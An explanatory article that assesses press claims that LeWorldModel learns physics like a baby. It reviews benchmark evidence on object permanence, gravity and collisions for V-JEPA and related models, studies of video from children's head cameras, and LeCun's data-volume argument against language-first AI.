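The background result is the most relevant to a claim about physics. Changing the colour of the floor almost eliminated success, even though the colour has no effect on how a block moves when pushed. LeWorldModel performed fairly well with backgrounds close to the original white and with green ones, perhaps because the goal marker is green, but failed with most other colours. Maes and colleagues suggest that the model relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

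*PhyLatent* (2026) found a similar effect on the cube task. Changing only the appearance of the scene changed which actions LeWorldModel's planner ranked highest and led to a failed attempt, even though the robot, the cube and the goal were in the same positions.

The training video never showed a differently coloured floor, so the model had no opportunity to learn that the colour is irrelevant. The error may also come mainly from the encoder. If it encodes the block's position incorrectly, the forecast will be wrong even when the predictor handles pushing correctly. Either way, the system as a whole has learned about pushing only in scenes that look a certain way. The software can also vary mass and friction, which would test the physics more directly, but the preprint reports no results for those changes.

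### Prediction error and successful plans

The benchmark also compared forecast errors in successful and failed plans, with 256 trials at each of four levels of unfamiliarity. Errors rose as the scenes became less familiar. But within each level, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so plans with small forecast errors did not reliably succeed.

Part of the reason may be that the error is an average over all 192 numbers in the vector. If a forecast is off by 1 in one number and exact in the rest, the average squared error is only 1/192, or about 0.005, but that number could still be important for locating the block. Conversely, a large error in numbers that have little to do with the task might do no harm.

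A plan can also fail because of how the planner scores it, even if the model's forecast is good. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that plan several steps ahead but carry out only the first part before replanning. Such a planner normally scores the state at the end of the full plan, even though the agent stops following the plan before then. Scoring the state at the end of the part it carries out repaired performance in Push-T and TwoRoom. Maes and colleagues' planner carries out the full plan, so this fault does not explain their results.

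*LeMario* (Bai, 2026) describes a clear case of a model that forecasts well but does not make good long-range plans. Bai rebuilt LeWorldModel's design from scratch and trained it on 737,134 frames of the video game Super Mario Bros., taken from 280 episodes across 32 levels. The game is a useful addition to the four original environments because Mario keeps some of his speed after the player releases a button.

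Bai tested the model on episodes it had not been trained on and compared its predictions with a forecast of no change, which is hard to beat when neighbouring frames are so similar. He also gave the model real frames with shuffled actions to check whether it used the actions. It passed both tests and predicted five steps ahead more accurately than strong baselines. With nearby goal images, its plans brought Mario to within two and five pixels of the targets.

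When Bai moved the goal farther into the level, the model could not reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle or guide him to a single distant goal image. Bai concluded that the model had learned to predict the game without learning how to make progress through it.

The planner's measure of success probably contributed to this. It rewards matching the whole goal image, and an image from far along the level also differs from the current one in scenery, enemies and the time on the clock. Until a rollout can reach the goal, matching those details gives little guidance about when to jump. The player has to get past the obstacle first, even if the next few frames look no more like the goal.

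## Object permanence, gravity and causality: which models have been tested

LeWorldModel's forecasting tests mostly involve objects in plain view that the agent itself moves. In Correio, Rios lists gravity, object permanence and causality as aims alongside movement, and also reports that the system can interpret simple situations when part of the information is not visible. The LeWorldModel preprint contains no test with hidden objects, none that isolates gravity, and no causal test beyond predicting the effects of the agent's own actions. Researchers have run such tests on other models, especially V-JEPA, a video model from LeCun's former group at Meta.

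### What the four environments contain

LeWorldModel is trained from scratch in each environment, so it can learn about gravity or hidden objects only if they affect what happens in that environment's video. Maes and colleagues do not discuss gravity, so the gravity entries below are inferences from the scenes' layouts.

| Environment | Can something hide an object? | Does gravity matter? | What causes movement? |
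|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | No, the map is flat | No | Actions move the dot |
| Push-T | No, the scene is flat | No | Actions move the dot, which pushes the block |
| Reacher | No, the arm moves in a plane | Apparently not | Actions turn the joints |
| OGBench-Cube | Perhaps briefly, when the arm covers the cube | Probably, once the gripper lets go | Actions move the arm, which carries the cube |

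The cube task gives the model its best chance to learn about gravity, but that chance is small. The scripted routine picks the cube up and puts it down, so the cube probably rarely falls freely. A model could predict most frames well by learning that the cube moves with the closed gripper.

A gravity test would have the gripper release the cube in mid-air. The cube would drop in one version and stay in place in the other. The test would also need a version with a support under the cube, where staying in place is normal. Without that control, a model that assigned high surprise to every motionless cube would appear to have learned gravity.

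### Hidden objects and a single-frame encoder

In a test of object permanence, an object moves behind a screen, stays hidden for a while, and then either reappears or does not. LeWorldModel's design limits how long it could keep track of the hidden object.

Suppose researchers added an opaque panel to Push-T and retrained the model so that panels were familiar. Frames in which the panel fully hides the dot look the same wherever the dot is, and the encoder sees one frame at a time, so it gives them all the same vector. The predictor receives three frames. If the oldest shows the dot disappearing behind the panel and the next two show only the panel, the predictor could still predict where the dot should come out. One frame later, all three frames show only the panel. The actions still show how the dot has moved since it disappeared, but nothing in the input shows where it went in.

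Feeding the model its own forecasts would probably not help. Training pushes each forecast to match the encoder's vector for the next frame. When that frame shows only the panel, the vector contains nothing about the hidden dot, so keeping the dot's position in the forecast would increase the loss. In TwoRoom, where the predictor uses a single frame, the model would lose the dot's position after one hidden frame. These limits are deductions from the published design. A version with a longer history could retain the position while the dot is hidden for longer.

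Correio describes a result about information that "não está visível" (is not visible). If this means hidden objects, the preprint reports no such result. The phrase may refer to the rollouts, in which the model does not receive the later frames. But the objects are in view at the start and nothing covers them, so a good rollout is not evidence of object permanence.

### Causes in the scene and the agent's own actions

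LeWorldModel's successful plans in Push-T and the tests with wrong actions indicate that it learns one basic kind of causal relation, between an action and its result.

A separate causal test would measure whether the model's predictions of the block's motion depend on the dot touching it. In Push-T, the block usually moves just after a moving dot gets close to it, and a model could learn this pattern without learning that contact matters. Researchers could compare a scene in which the dot pushes the block with one in which the dot stops just short and the block moves anyway. They could also show the dot pressing on the block while the block stays still.

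None of the four environments has two objects that can collide without the agent's involvement, so the preprint could not have tested the kind of collision psychologists show infants, such as a cylinder rolling into a toy.

### How paired videos test a model

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues ran tests of this kind on V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). During training, V-JEPA sees ordinary videos with large regions masked out and learns to predict its encoder's description of the missing parts. For the test, it receives the first frames of a short clip and predicts the description of the frames that follow. Surprise is the average absolute difference between the prediction and the description of what happened. The researchers repeat this along the whole video and average the surprise values.

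The test videos come in pairs that match except for an event in one video that breaks a physical rule. The model gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right.

Matching the videos in a pair is not enough if one kind of ending is always harder to predict, so the IntPhys benchmarks use sets of four videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a silver ball rolling down a path, with or without a brick in its way.

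| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball turns aside |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

Suppose a model's error is always *a* when the ball rolls straight on and *b* when it turns aside, whether or not a brick is in its path. The error on the impossible video minus the error on the possible one is then *a* − *b* with the brick and *b* − *a* without it. One of these is positive and the other negative, so the model gets one of the two pairs right and scores 50 per cent. To score higher, its error must depend on both the ball's path and whether the brick is there.

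Such controls matter because models can partly solve many video benchmarks using superficial cues in appearance or motion, according to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). The paper adds that a benchmark score alone does not fully distinguish sensitivity to physics from a general ability to follow how videos change.

### V-JEPA's scores by property

Garrido and colleagues used three video collections. IntPhys has about 360 simulated videos in the public portion they tested, GRASP has about 4,000 simulated videos, and InfLevel-lab has about 4,000 real ones. The largest V-JEPA model got 98 per cent of pairs right on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab.

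To test individual properties, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA model and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The untrained networks show how well a model can score from accidental differences between the videos. The table gives the average percentage of pairs the models got right for each property where training made a statistically significant difference.

| Property | Collection | V-JEPA | Untrained |
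|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

Training did not significantly improve V-JEPA's results on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab. Collision is the closest of these tests to a test of causality. Its impossible event is an object that stays still when a similar moving object hits it. Of Correio's three aims, the evidence for V-JEPA is therefore good for object permanence, mixed for gravity and absent for causality.

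The researchers chose the number of starting frames that gave each model its best score on each property, so the results are the highest each model can achieve. Using the same number of frames for every property lowered V-JEPA's scores, but they stayed above chance.

#### Permanence against human judges

Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with people recruited online on a larger private set of IntPhys videos. When the impossible event happened behind a screen, the largest model got 0.56 per cent of the object-permanence pairs wrong and people got 15 per cent wrong.

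Judging each video alone is harder because some videos are difficult to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. On that task, the model's error rate for hidden events was 28.1 per cent for permanence and 43.9 per cent for continuity, compared with 30 and 47 per cent for people. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent, so the model's near-perfect score depends heavily on having a matched video for comparison.

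A model can also get the right answer from a part of the video unrelated to the violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* measured surprise only where and when the violation was visible. On continuity videos from the collection made for PLATO, a large V-JEPA model improved from about 68 to 73 per cent under this stricter measure. A small one trained on video from children's head cameras fell from about 80 to 54 per cent, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the videos. All four models in the study scored below 50 per cent on inertia under both measures.

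#### Gravity with and without support

In InfLevel-lab's gravity test, an opening scene shows whether a container has a bottom, and a later scene shows an object dropping into it. Interpreting the later scene requires remembering the opening one. V-JEPA processes clips of only three or four seconds, too short to connect the two scenes. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if all the containers were ordinary, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of untrained networks. The improvement may therefore come partly from accidental cues.

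The 98.1 per cent score for support in GRASP should also be read with caution. In Hristov and colleagues' falling-ball test, the newer V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not there was a platform beneath it. They also set a single threshold for classifying these videos as impossible and applied it to 256 new arrangements. The classifications were correct 80.7 per cent of the time over an opening but only 27.1 per cent over a solid platform, an average of 53.9 per cent.

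A model that has a high prediction error whenever an object is stopped will pass any support test in which the impossible video always shows something hanging in the air. In another of their experiments, which used 192 videos of objects interacting, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model also had a higher average error when a single frame was repeated than when the original clip played, even though a motionless scene is physically possible. These results are for V-JEPA 2, so they are only a possible explanation for the earlier model's score on GRASP.

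#### Collisions

Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA's weakness on collisions and solidity may come from training videos in which objects interact too rarely, or from a frame rate too low to capture precise contact. They also suggest that a model might have to act on objects to learn how they interact, which would require adding actions to its input. LeWorldModel already takes actions as input, so testing it on collisions would help test this idea.

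### Models that predict pixels or text

Garrido and colleagues used the same three collections to test VideoMAEv2, which fills in the missing pixels of a masked video, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produce text but also accept images or video. All three models did only slightly better than untrained networks.

The researchers tested the language models differently, giving them both videos and asking them to say in words which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini did not choose in roughly 10 to 15 per cent of cases, for example answering that both videos were plausible, and the researchers counted these answers as errors. A low score could therefore reflect difficulty with the question or with handling two videos at once, as well as a weak grasp of physics. Garrido and colleagues caution against concluding from the scores that such models cannot learn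 intuitive physics.

A later comparison by Bordes and colleagues weakened the contrast between pixel prediction and the JEPA design, which predicts learned descriptions. VideoMAEv2 again did poorly on IntPhys, scoring 59.4 per cent, but Cosmos, a video model trained to predict future frames, scored 85.4 per cent, close to V-JEPA 2's 87.2 per cent. Cosmos makes its predictions in a compressed form designed for reconstructing pictures, and Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel predictors.

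### Harder scenes in IntPhys 2

V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent left little room for improvement, so researchers at Meta built a harder benchmark. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos in realistic settings with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. In every test, an object goes out of view, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The videos test permanence, continuity, solidity and the expectation that objects keep their properties, but they do not test gravity.

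The table gives percentages of correct answers. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. They tested each model only once on the held-out set, whose answers are not public.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
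| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's accuracy fell from near-perfect to little better than guessing. V-JEPA 2's 56.4 per cent on the held-out set corresponds to 97 correct pairs out of 172. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 18 attempts.

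The gap between the models and people is wider than it looks from the scores, because the prediction-based models compared two matched videos, whereas people rated single videos. People had seen only ten examples before rating, all of them possible. Each video's human rating was the majority judgment of three people.

On permanence, people were right at least 99 per cent of the time, while V-JEPA scored 63 per cent with a fixed camera and 68 per cent with a moving one. V-JEPA 2's best single score was 75 per cent, on continuity with a moving camera, but Bordes and colleagues warn that scores on such small subsets vary a good deal by chance.

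The models also did badly when the camera stood still, so its movement doesn't explain the drop. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is the problem, because a model has to keep track of an object for longer in these videos and V-JEPA processes only a few seconds at a time. If that is the main reason, the models may have the right expectations but lose track of the objects they apply to. The scores alone can't distinguish this from a failure to learn the expectations at all.

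### Scores in 2026

Two papers from 2026 tested for physical knowledge inside video models by training probes on the models' internal representations to tell possible videos from impossible ones. This test is easier to pass than one that measures surprise, because a probe can use information that the model does not use in its predictions.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used probes to test three video generators and four video encoders, including a larger V-JEPA 2, on the four properties in IntPhys 2. Every model scored between about 55 and 68 per cent, well below its results on IntPhys and InfLevel. The video generators did about as well as the encoders.

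In tests by Hristov and colleagues, a large V-JEPA 2 model scored 57.9 per cent, a large VideoMAE model scored 49.2 per cent, and simple statistics such as colours and differences between frames scored 50.0 per cent. When they used only the original videos, without altered colours or brightness, V-JEPA 2 scored 54.8 per cent, and its lead over the simple statistics was no longer clear.

The original IntPhys is nearly solved for matched pairs, but the 2026 scores on IntPhys 2 are still below 70 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for humans. Both 2026 papers tested only video models. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced both, so those scores do not show what current multimodal models can do.

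### Why V-JEPA's results do not carry over

V-JEPA and LeWorldModel both predict descriptions instead of pixels, but they differ in almost everything else that could affect these tests. The V-JEPA column covers the largest of the original V-JEPA models.

| | V-JEPA | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Training video | About 2 million natural videos | 10,000 or 20,000 episodes from one simulator |
| Parameters | About 655 million | About 15 million |
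| What the encoder sees | Clips of 16 frames | One frame |
| Training task | Fill in masked parts of a clip | Forecast the next frame's vector |
| Actions | None | Part of every forecast |

Size may matter less than it appears to in the table. Garrido and colleagues found that a V-JEPA model with 115 million parameters, about eight times as many as LeWorldModel, scored above 85 per cent on IntPhys. A model trained on only 128 hours of unique video stayed above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property they tested. Those 128 hours contain about 2.5 million frames at V-JEPA's frame rate, fewer than the 3.9 million simulator steps in LeWorldModel's Push-T recordings.

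The content of the video seems to matter more. V-JEPA did best when trained on instructional videos, such as cooking lessons, and scored close to chance when trained only on short clips of single movements, such as throwing something. LeWorldModel's training scenes are far less varied than either kind of video, with one or two moving bodies and nothing to block them from view.

LeWorldModel's encoder also differs from V-JEPA's in that it can't use earlier frames when it encodes a frame, which matters directly for object permanence. V-JEPA encodes the whole test clip before selecting the later frames, so its representation of a frame with a hidden ball can reflect earlier frames in which the ball was visible.

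Researchers can't simply run LeWorldModel on IntPhys, because its predictor requires an agent's actions as input and the videos have no agent. Its encoder was also trained on scenes from only one simulator, and changing the colour of the floor in Push-T made most of its plans fail. A fair test would need hidden objects, falls and collisions in scenes like those it was trained on.

Some coverage may have confused LeWorldModel with V-JEPA. Nearly eight months before Correio's article, Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) introduced V-JEPA by describing a test of object permanence in six-month-old infants, then said that some AI models now have this notion too. Researchers tested V-JEPA on several properties, including permanence and gravity, which are two of the aims Correio describes. But Rios does not mention V-JEPA, so this confusion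 is only a possibility.

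## Whether the model learns the way a baby does

Correio's headline also makes a claim about how LeWorldModel learns. The article's reason is that, according to Rios, training the AI to observe simulated environments creates a representation "mais próxima da experiência humana" (closer to human experience).

Saying that the model learns like a baby could mean that it learns without labels or rewards, by watching, by acting, or from little data. It could also mean that the model ends up with expectations that apply to new scenes. LeWorldModel resembles a baby in some of these respects and differs sharply in others.

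LeCun has been more cautious than the headline. Four days after the preprint appeared, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) wrote in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current AI models still cannot learn as humans do. Their paper is about AI in general, but much of its criticism applies to LeWorldModel.

### Learning without labels or rewards

LeWorldModel learns by predicting what comes next, without object labels, rewards or text. This is its closest resemblance to a baby, since babies probably learn partly by prediction too. Dupoux and colleagues describe infants as learning a model of the world from observation, and cite infants' surprise at impossible events as a sign of this.

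But babies also learn in other ways. In the same paper's example, a toddler with a new toy may explore it at random, imitate another child or follow an adult's instructions. LeWorldModel's training resembles only one part of how babies learn.

LeWorldModel learns from video of a program's behaviour, and it also receives the program's exact action at every step. A baby has similar information about its own movements, because its brain keeps track of the commands it sends to the muscles, but when it watches someone else push a toy, it has no access to that person's motor commands. Maes and colleagues suggest that a future version could work out the actions from the video, which would bring it closer to a baby watching another person.

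Dupoux and colleagues also argue that AI developers do much of the learning for a model by collecting the data and designing the training. This is true of LeWorldModel, whose developers chose the recordings, set the weight of the second loss term and decided that ten passes through the data were enough.

### How much the model saw

| Environment | Episodes | Average steps per episode | Total steps |
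|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 10,000 | 92 | 0.92 million |
| Push-T | 20,000 | 196 | 3.92 million |
| OGBench-Cube | 10,000 | 200 | 2 million |
| Reacher | 10,000 | 200 | 2 million |

The four sets add up to 8.84 million steps, but each model trained only on its own set, which it went through ten times. The Push-T model therefore trained on about 39 million steps, counting repeats.

The preprint doesn't give the duration of a step, so the length of the recordings can only be estimated. At 10 steps per second, the Push-T recordings would cover about 109 hours, the cube and Reacher recordings 56 hours each, and the TwoRoom recordings 26 hours. At 30 steps per second, each figure would be a third as large.

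A baby awake for ten hours a day would have about 760 hours of experience by two and a half months, the youngest age at which infants have passed tests of continuity and solidity. Newborns are awake less than that, so the real figure is lower, but it is probably still well above the model's total for any one environment.

Measured in hours, LeWorldModel does learn from little data, but all of those hours cover one narrow activity. The Push-T model was trained on 20,000 expert episodes with the same T-shaped block, while a baby's hours are spread over faces, rooms, meals and hundreds of objects. The model learned a great deal about one block from 109 hours, which is a different achievement from learning a little about objects in general, as a baby does in 760 hours. The preprint's conclusion describes the model as more data-efficient than earlier approaches, but those approaches are other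 AI models.

### Watching and acting

LeWorldModel learns entirely from fixed recordings in which another program chose the actions. Almost from the start, babies have some control over what they learn from. Dupoux and colleagues point out that newborns turn towards faces and speech, and that infants pay most attention to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex. Later, babies seek out what interests them and learn to walk by trial and error.

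This control matters when a learner's predictions are poor. Suppose LeWorldModel predicts badly whenever the dot hits the inner corner of the T. A baby with a similar problem could push the corner again and see what happens. The model can learn only from corner pushes already in its recordings, and there may be none if the expert avoided the corner. In their May paper on testing world models, Maes and colleagues similarly note that contacts between objects may occur only under particular behaviour, which the training data may lack.

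Dupoux and colleagues add that systems trained only by observation have difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. LeWorldModel has an advantage over a system trained only on video, because its recordings pair each action with its result. But the recorded actions are goal-directed, so certain actions nearly always occur in certain situations. A learner that chose its own actions could break these patterns by trying different actions in the same situations.

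LeWorldModel acts when it plans, but its parameters are fixed by then, so it doesn't learn from failed plans. The software that Maes and colleagues released with their May paper can alternate between collecting data and training, which would let a model learn from its own attempts, but the published LeWorldModel did not learn this way.

### Expectations in new scenes

The preprint reports no test of whether a model trained in one environment can predict or plan in another, so it gives no evidence that LeWorldModel learned anything about objects in general.

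Infants in looking-time experiments face a new scene almost every time. Baillargeon's infants had never seen her stage, and they had handled the yellow box for only a few seconds. If they expected the box to stop the screen, they were applying something learned elsewhere, or present from birth, to unfamiliar things. Their expectations have gaps, as their slow progress from screens to tubes shows, but they carry over from home to the laboratory.

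LeWorldModel often fails after much smaller changes, such as a new floor colour in Push-T. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports a more mixed result for the cube task, where the researchers changed the scene without retraining the model. LeWorldModel still performed fairly well when they changed the cube's colour or size, or the arm's colour. A new background colour or camera angle lowered its success rate to close to 48 per cent, the rate random actions achieve in that test.

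The camera result shows a clear difference between LeWorldModel's training and a baby's experience. A baby sees the same toy from many angles as it moves its head. The model sees each training scene from only one viewpoint, and nothing in its training requires it to recognise the scene from another.

### Video from children's head cameras

Some researchers have trained models on video from cameras worn on children's heads, which tests more directly what a child's experience can teach. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that these video collections have grown from 143 hours in a 2016 study to about 400 hours from three children in SAYCam and more than 800 hours in BabyView.

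Earlier models trained on such video were mostly tested on recognition. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024), for example, used recordings from one child aged 6 to 31 months. Its models could learn to recognise kinds of action from a few labelled examples, but this shows little about whether they could predict how objects behave.

Aw, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied physical reasoning in *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences*. They trained several models on about 800 hours of BabyView video. One model predicted a later frame from an earlier frame and a few small patches of the later one. Another predicted optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves.

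To test them, the researchers specified where one patch of an object would move and had the model predict the rest. For instance, if a patch on a cup moves to the left, the whole cup should move with it. The test had ten examples in each of five categories:

- motion caused by a hand
- cohesion, meaning that an object moves as a whole
- containment
- support
- solidity and the transfer of force between objects

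Each example ran eight times with different random settings, for 400 trials per model. A prediction counted as correct if it was more similar to the real outcome than to the starting picture.

All the models predicted cohesion. The only models that succeeded in the other categories used optical flow or were trained on more than 6,000 hours of varied video from other sources. The models also relied on two components that were not trained on BabyView, one that converts pictures into discrete codes and one that extracts the flow. The BabyView models succeeded in those categories only with flow, so the children's video alone can't explain their success there.

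### The 2026 follow-up

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) removed that weakness in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained their model, BabyZWM, only on BabyView, which by then had 868 hours of video from 34 children.

BabyZWM trains on pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It receives all of the first frame and a random 10 per cent of the second frame, and fills in the rest. The first frame shows what the scene looks like, and the few visible patches of the second frame show how things have moved. To do well, the model has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

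The new physics test uses pictures of a hand and one or two objects on a table. The model receives the scene before the hand moves, the hand's new position, and a few patches at the border, which show that the camera hasn't moved. It then predicts the picture after the hand moves. The five categories are cohesion, two kinds of support, the transfer of force between objects, and separation, in which moving one object should leave a distant one where it is. Each category has 20 pairs of pictures, and the test runs each pair eight times, for 800 trials.

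The table compares the larger BabyZWM model, which has a billion parameters, with two versions of V-JEPA 2. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | Training video | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| BabyZWM | BabyView | 95% by pixels, 99% by perceptual similarity |
| V-JEPA 2 | Its standard training video | 96% |
| V-JEPA 2, retrained | BabyView | 37% |

V-JEPA 2 does not produce pictures, so Aw and colleagues compared its predicted descriptions with those of the two real frames. Its scores are therefore not strictly comparable with BabyZWM's. The difference between the two V-JEPA 2 scores is more informative because both use the same measure. With children's video, the model's predictions were usually closer to the starting scene than to the outcome.

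This result gives reason not to assume that a JEPA will learn physics from a baby's experience, but it doesn't show that the design can't. The researchers retrained V-JEPA 2 with its default settings, which may suit other video better, and the retrained model still learned features useful for recognising actions and objects. Nobody has reported training LeWorldModel on BabyView.

BabyZWM's own score is somewhat lenient, because a prediction can be closer to the outcome than to the starting picture and still put an object in the wrong place. A stricter measure compared the predicted and real motion of the object being handled. In pictures 256 pixels wide, the average error was about 7 pixels for cohesion but more than 20 for both kinds of support.

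#### One child's experience

Aw and colleagues also trained a version on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded when the child was between 9 and 30 months old. It did about as well as the full model on most tasks. They then showed each clip only once and in order of the child's age, shuffling clips within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Performance remained similar.

This is much closer to how a child encounters the world than LeWorldModel's ten passes through thousands of similar episodes. It also addresses the practical worry that when a model learns in sequence, new experience might erase what it learned earlier.

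The full model made 80 per cent of its eventual gain in physics score in the first 8.7 per cent of training, equivalent to about eight days of waking experience. It needed about 70 per cent of training to make the same share of its gain in picking out whole objects. Aw and colleagues caution that the order in which these abilities appeared partly reflects how hard each test is, so it can't yet be matched to the ages at which infants pass similar tests.

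#### What the head-camera results can settle

The 2026 results are good evidence that a child's ordinary visual experience contains enough information to learn some basic physics, at least over fractions of a second. LeWorldModel cannot provide such evidence because it learned from 20,000 episodes of a dot pushing a block, which is unlike any child's experience.

The results do not cover object permanence. BabyZWM sees only two frames, and Aw and colleagues left hidden objects out of the test because tracking them requires a longer memory. They also tried the model on 12 scenes in which a heavy object met a light one. Its predictions looked sensible, but the researchers describe this test as preliminary and give no score.

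The children's ages limit what the results can show about the origins of intuitive physics. BabyView's recordings begin when children are about five months old, but younger infants already pass tests of continuity and solidity. A model that learns from this video therefore does not show that the first two months of life would have been enough.

BabyZWM also starts with some help, because the researchers wrote the procedures that extract its answers, such as moving one patch and checking what moves with it. They suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, while the knowledge comes from experience. This is a possible middle position between the nativist and learning accounts, but the model's success does not show that babies work this way.

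BabyZWM also does not learn by acting. The video reflects a child's choices about where to look and what to pick up, and the model benefits from those choices without making any itself.

Training LeWorldModel's design on the same video would test the baby comparison much more directly. The main obstacle is that the design needs an action at every step, and head-camera video doesn't record the child's hand movements. BabyView includes readings from a head-motion sensor, which Aw and colleagues used in 2025 to train a model that predicts how the view changes when the head turns. Those readings could serve as LeWorldModel's actions, but they would describe only the child's head movements, not the pushes and grasps that move objects.

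## What the results add to AMI Labs' case against language-first AI

LeWorldModel is not an AMI Labs product. Maes and colleagues list their affiliations as Mila and the Université de Montréal, New York University, Samsung SAIL and Brown University. The link to the company is LeCun, who co-wrote the preprint and is AMI Labs' executive chairman.

Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs after about twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist. With $1.03 billion in funding, the company is one of the best-financed bets against the AI mainstream, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It wants to build agents that use world models to reason and plan, and hopes to eventually become the main provider of intelligent systems.

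Those aims come from *World Models*, LeCun's (2026) slides for his April lecture at Brown. The title slide lists New York University and AMI Labs, and several slides show LeWorldModel's training method and planning results. But LeCun cited V-JEPA for the claim that a JEPA has learned "some level of common sense", so he claimed less for LeWorldModel than the newspapers did.

### The argument in four premises

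LeCun has made his case in talks and interviews throughout 2026. It has four main premises:

1. Text carries too little of the world. A four-year-old has taken in as much data by sight as the largest language model has from text.
2. Predicting tokens or pixels is the wrong target for physical data, because much of the detail in video is unpredictable. Tokens are the pieces of text, or of pictures, that a language model processes.
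3. A model that predicts an abstract description, as a JEPA does, can ignore that detail and learn how the world works.
4. Planning requires such a model, because an agent needs to predict what its actions would do before it chooses one.

Yann LeCun concludes that large language models will not lead to human-level AI. In July he called them a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he said this type of technology was not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). On 30 November, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a narrower claim in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI.

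The narrower claim could be true without counting against the leading language models, since they now learn from both images and text. To argue against those models, LeCun needs his premises about prediction and planning as well as the one about text.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

The April slides give the inputs for the comparison with a child.

| | Language model | Four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
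| Amount | 30 trillion tokens | 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds |
| Data rate | 3 bytes per token | 2 million nerve fibres at 1 byte per second each |
| Total | 90 trillion bytes | 115 trillion bytes |

The arithmetic is right, except that LeCun rounds the child's total down to 110 trillion. He also says a person would need 400,000 years to read the text, which is correct for 20 trillion words if the person reads 250 words a minute for nine hours a day. IT之家's figure of several thousand years is about a hundred times too low.

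The figures in this comparison are rough. If each nerve fibre carried less than about 0.8 bytes per second, the language model would have received more data than the child. But LeCun's argument depends only on the two amounts being roughly equal, so an error of that size wouldn't undermine it.

A more serious problem is that bytes measure how much storage data takes up, not how much knowledge it contains. By this count, a child who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, equivalent to 1.6 billion words of text.

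The 3.92 million steps of Push-T in LeWorldModel's training data would take up about 590 billion bytes as uncompressed frames. But five numbers per step are enough to describe what changes from frame to frame: two coordinates for the dot, two for the block, and the block's angle. At four bytes per number, they would take up 78 million bytes, about 7,500 times less.

LeCun's case for the JEPA design rests on the idea that a learner should discard most of the detail in video. If so, that detail should not count towards how much a child has learned. He could reply that repetition is useful, since a child may learn that objects persist by seeing them stay put for hours. That is plausible, but then the relevant measure is which regularities the data contains rather than its size in bytes.

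More video does not guarantee understanding either. According to LeCun's slides, V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, over 60 times the waking hours of a four-year-old, yet it did little better than chance on IntPhys 2. People who are blind from birth learn how objects behave through touch and hearing, which shows that this learning doesn't require 115 trillion bytes of visual data, though not that text is enough.

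LeWorldModel learned where objects are and how pushes move them without any text. This supports part of AMI Labs' case against language-first AI, because it shows that text is not necessary for learning usable dynamics, at least in a narrow simulator. But LeCun's premise is that text is not sufficient, and the preprint doesn't test that because it includes no model trained on text.

### Predicting tokens, pixels or abstract descriptions

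In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun argued that the method behind language models fails on video. A language model cannot know which word comes next, but it can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. LeCun said nobody can do the same for every possible video frame. A frame of the size LeWorldModel uses, with 256 levels for each colour value, has 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible versions, a number with more than 362,000 digits.

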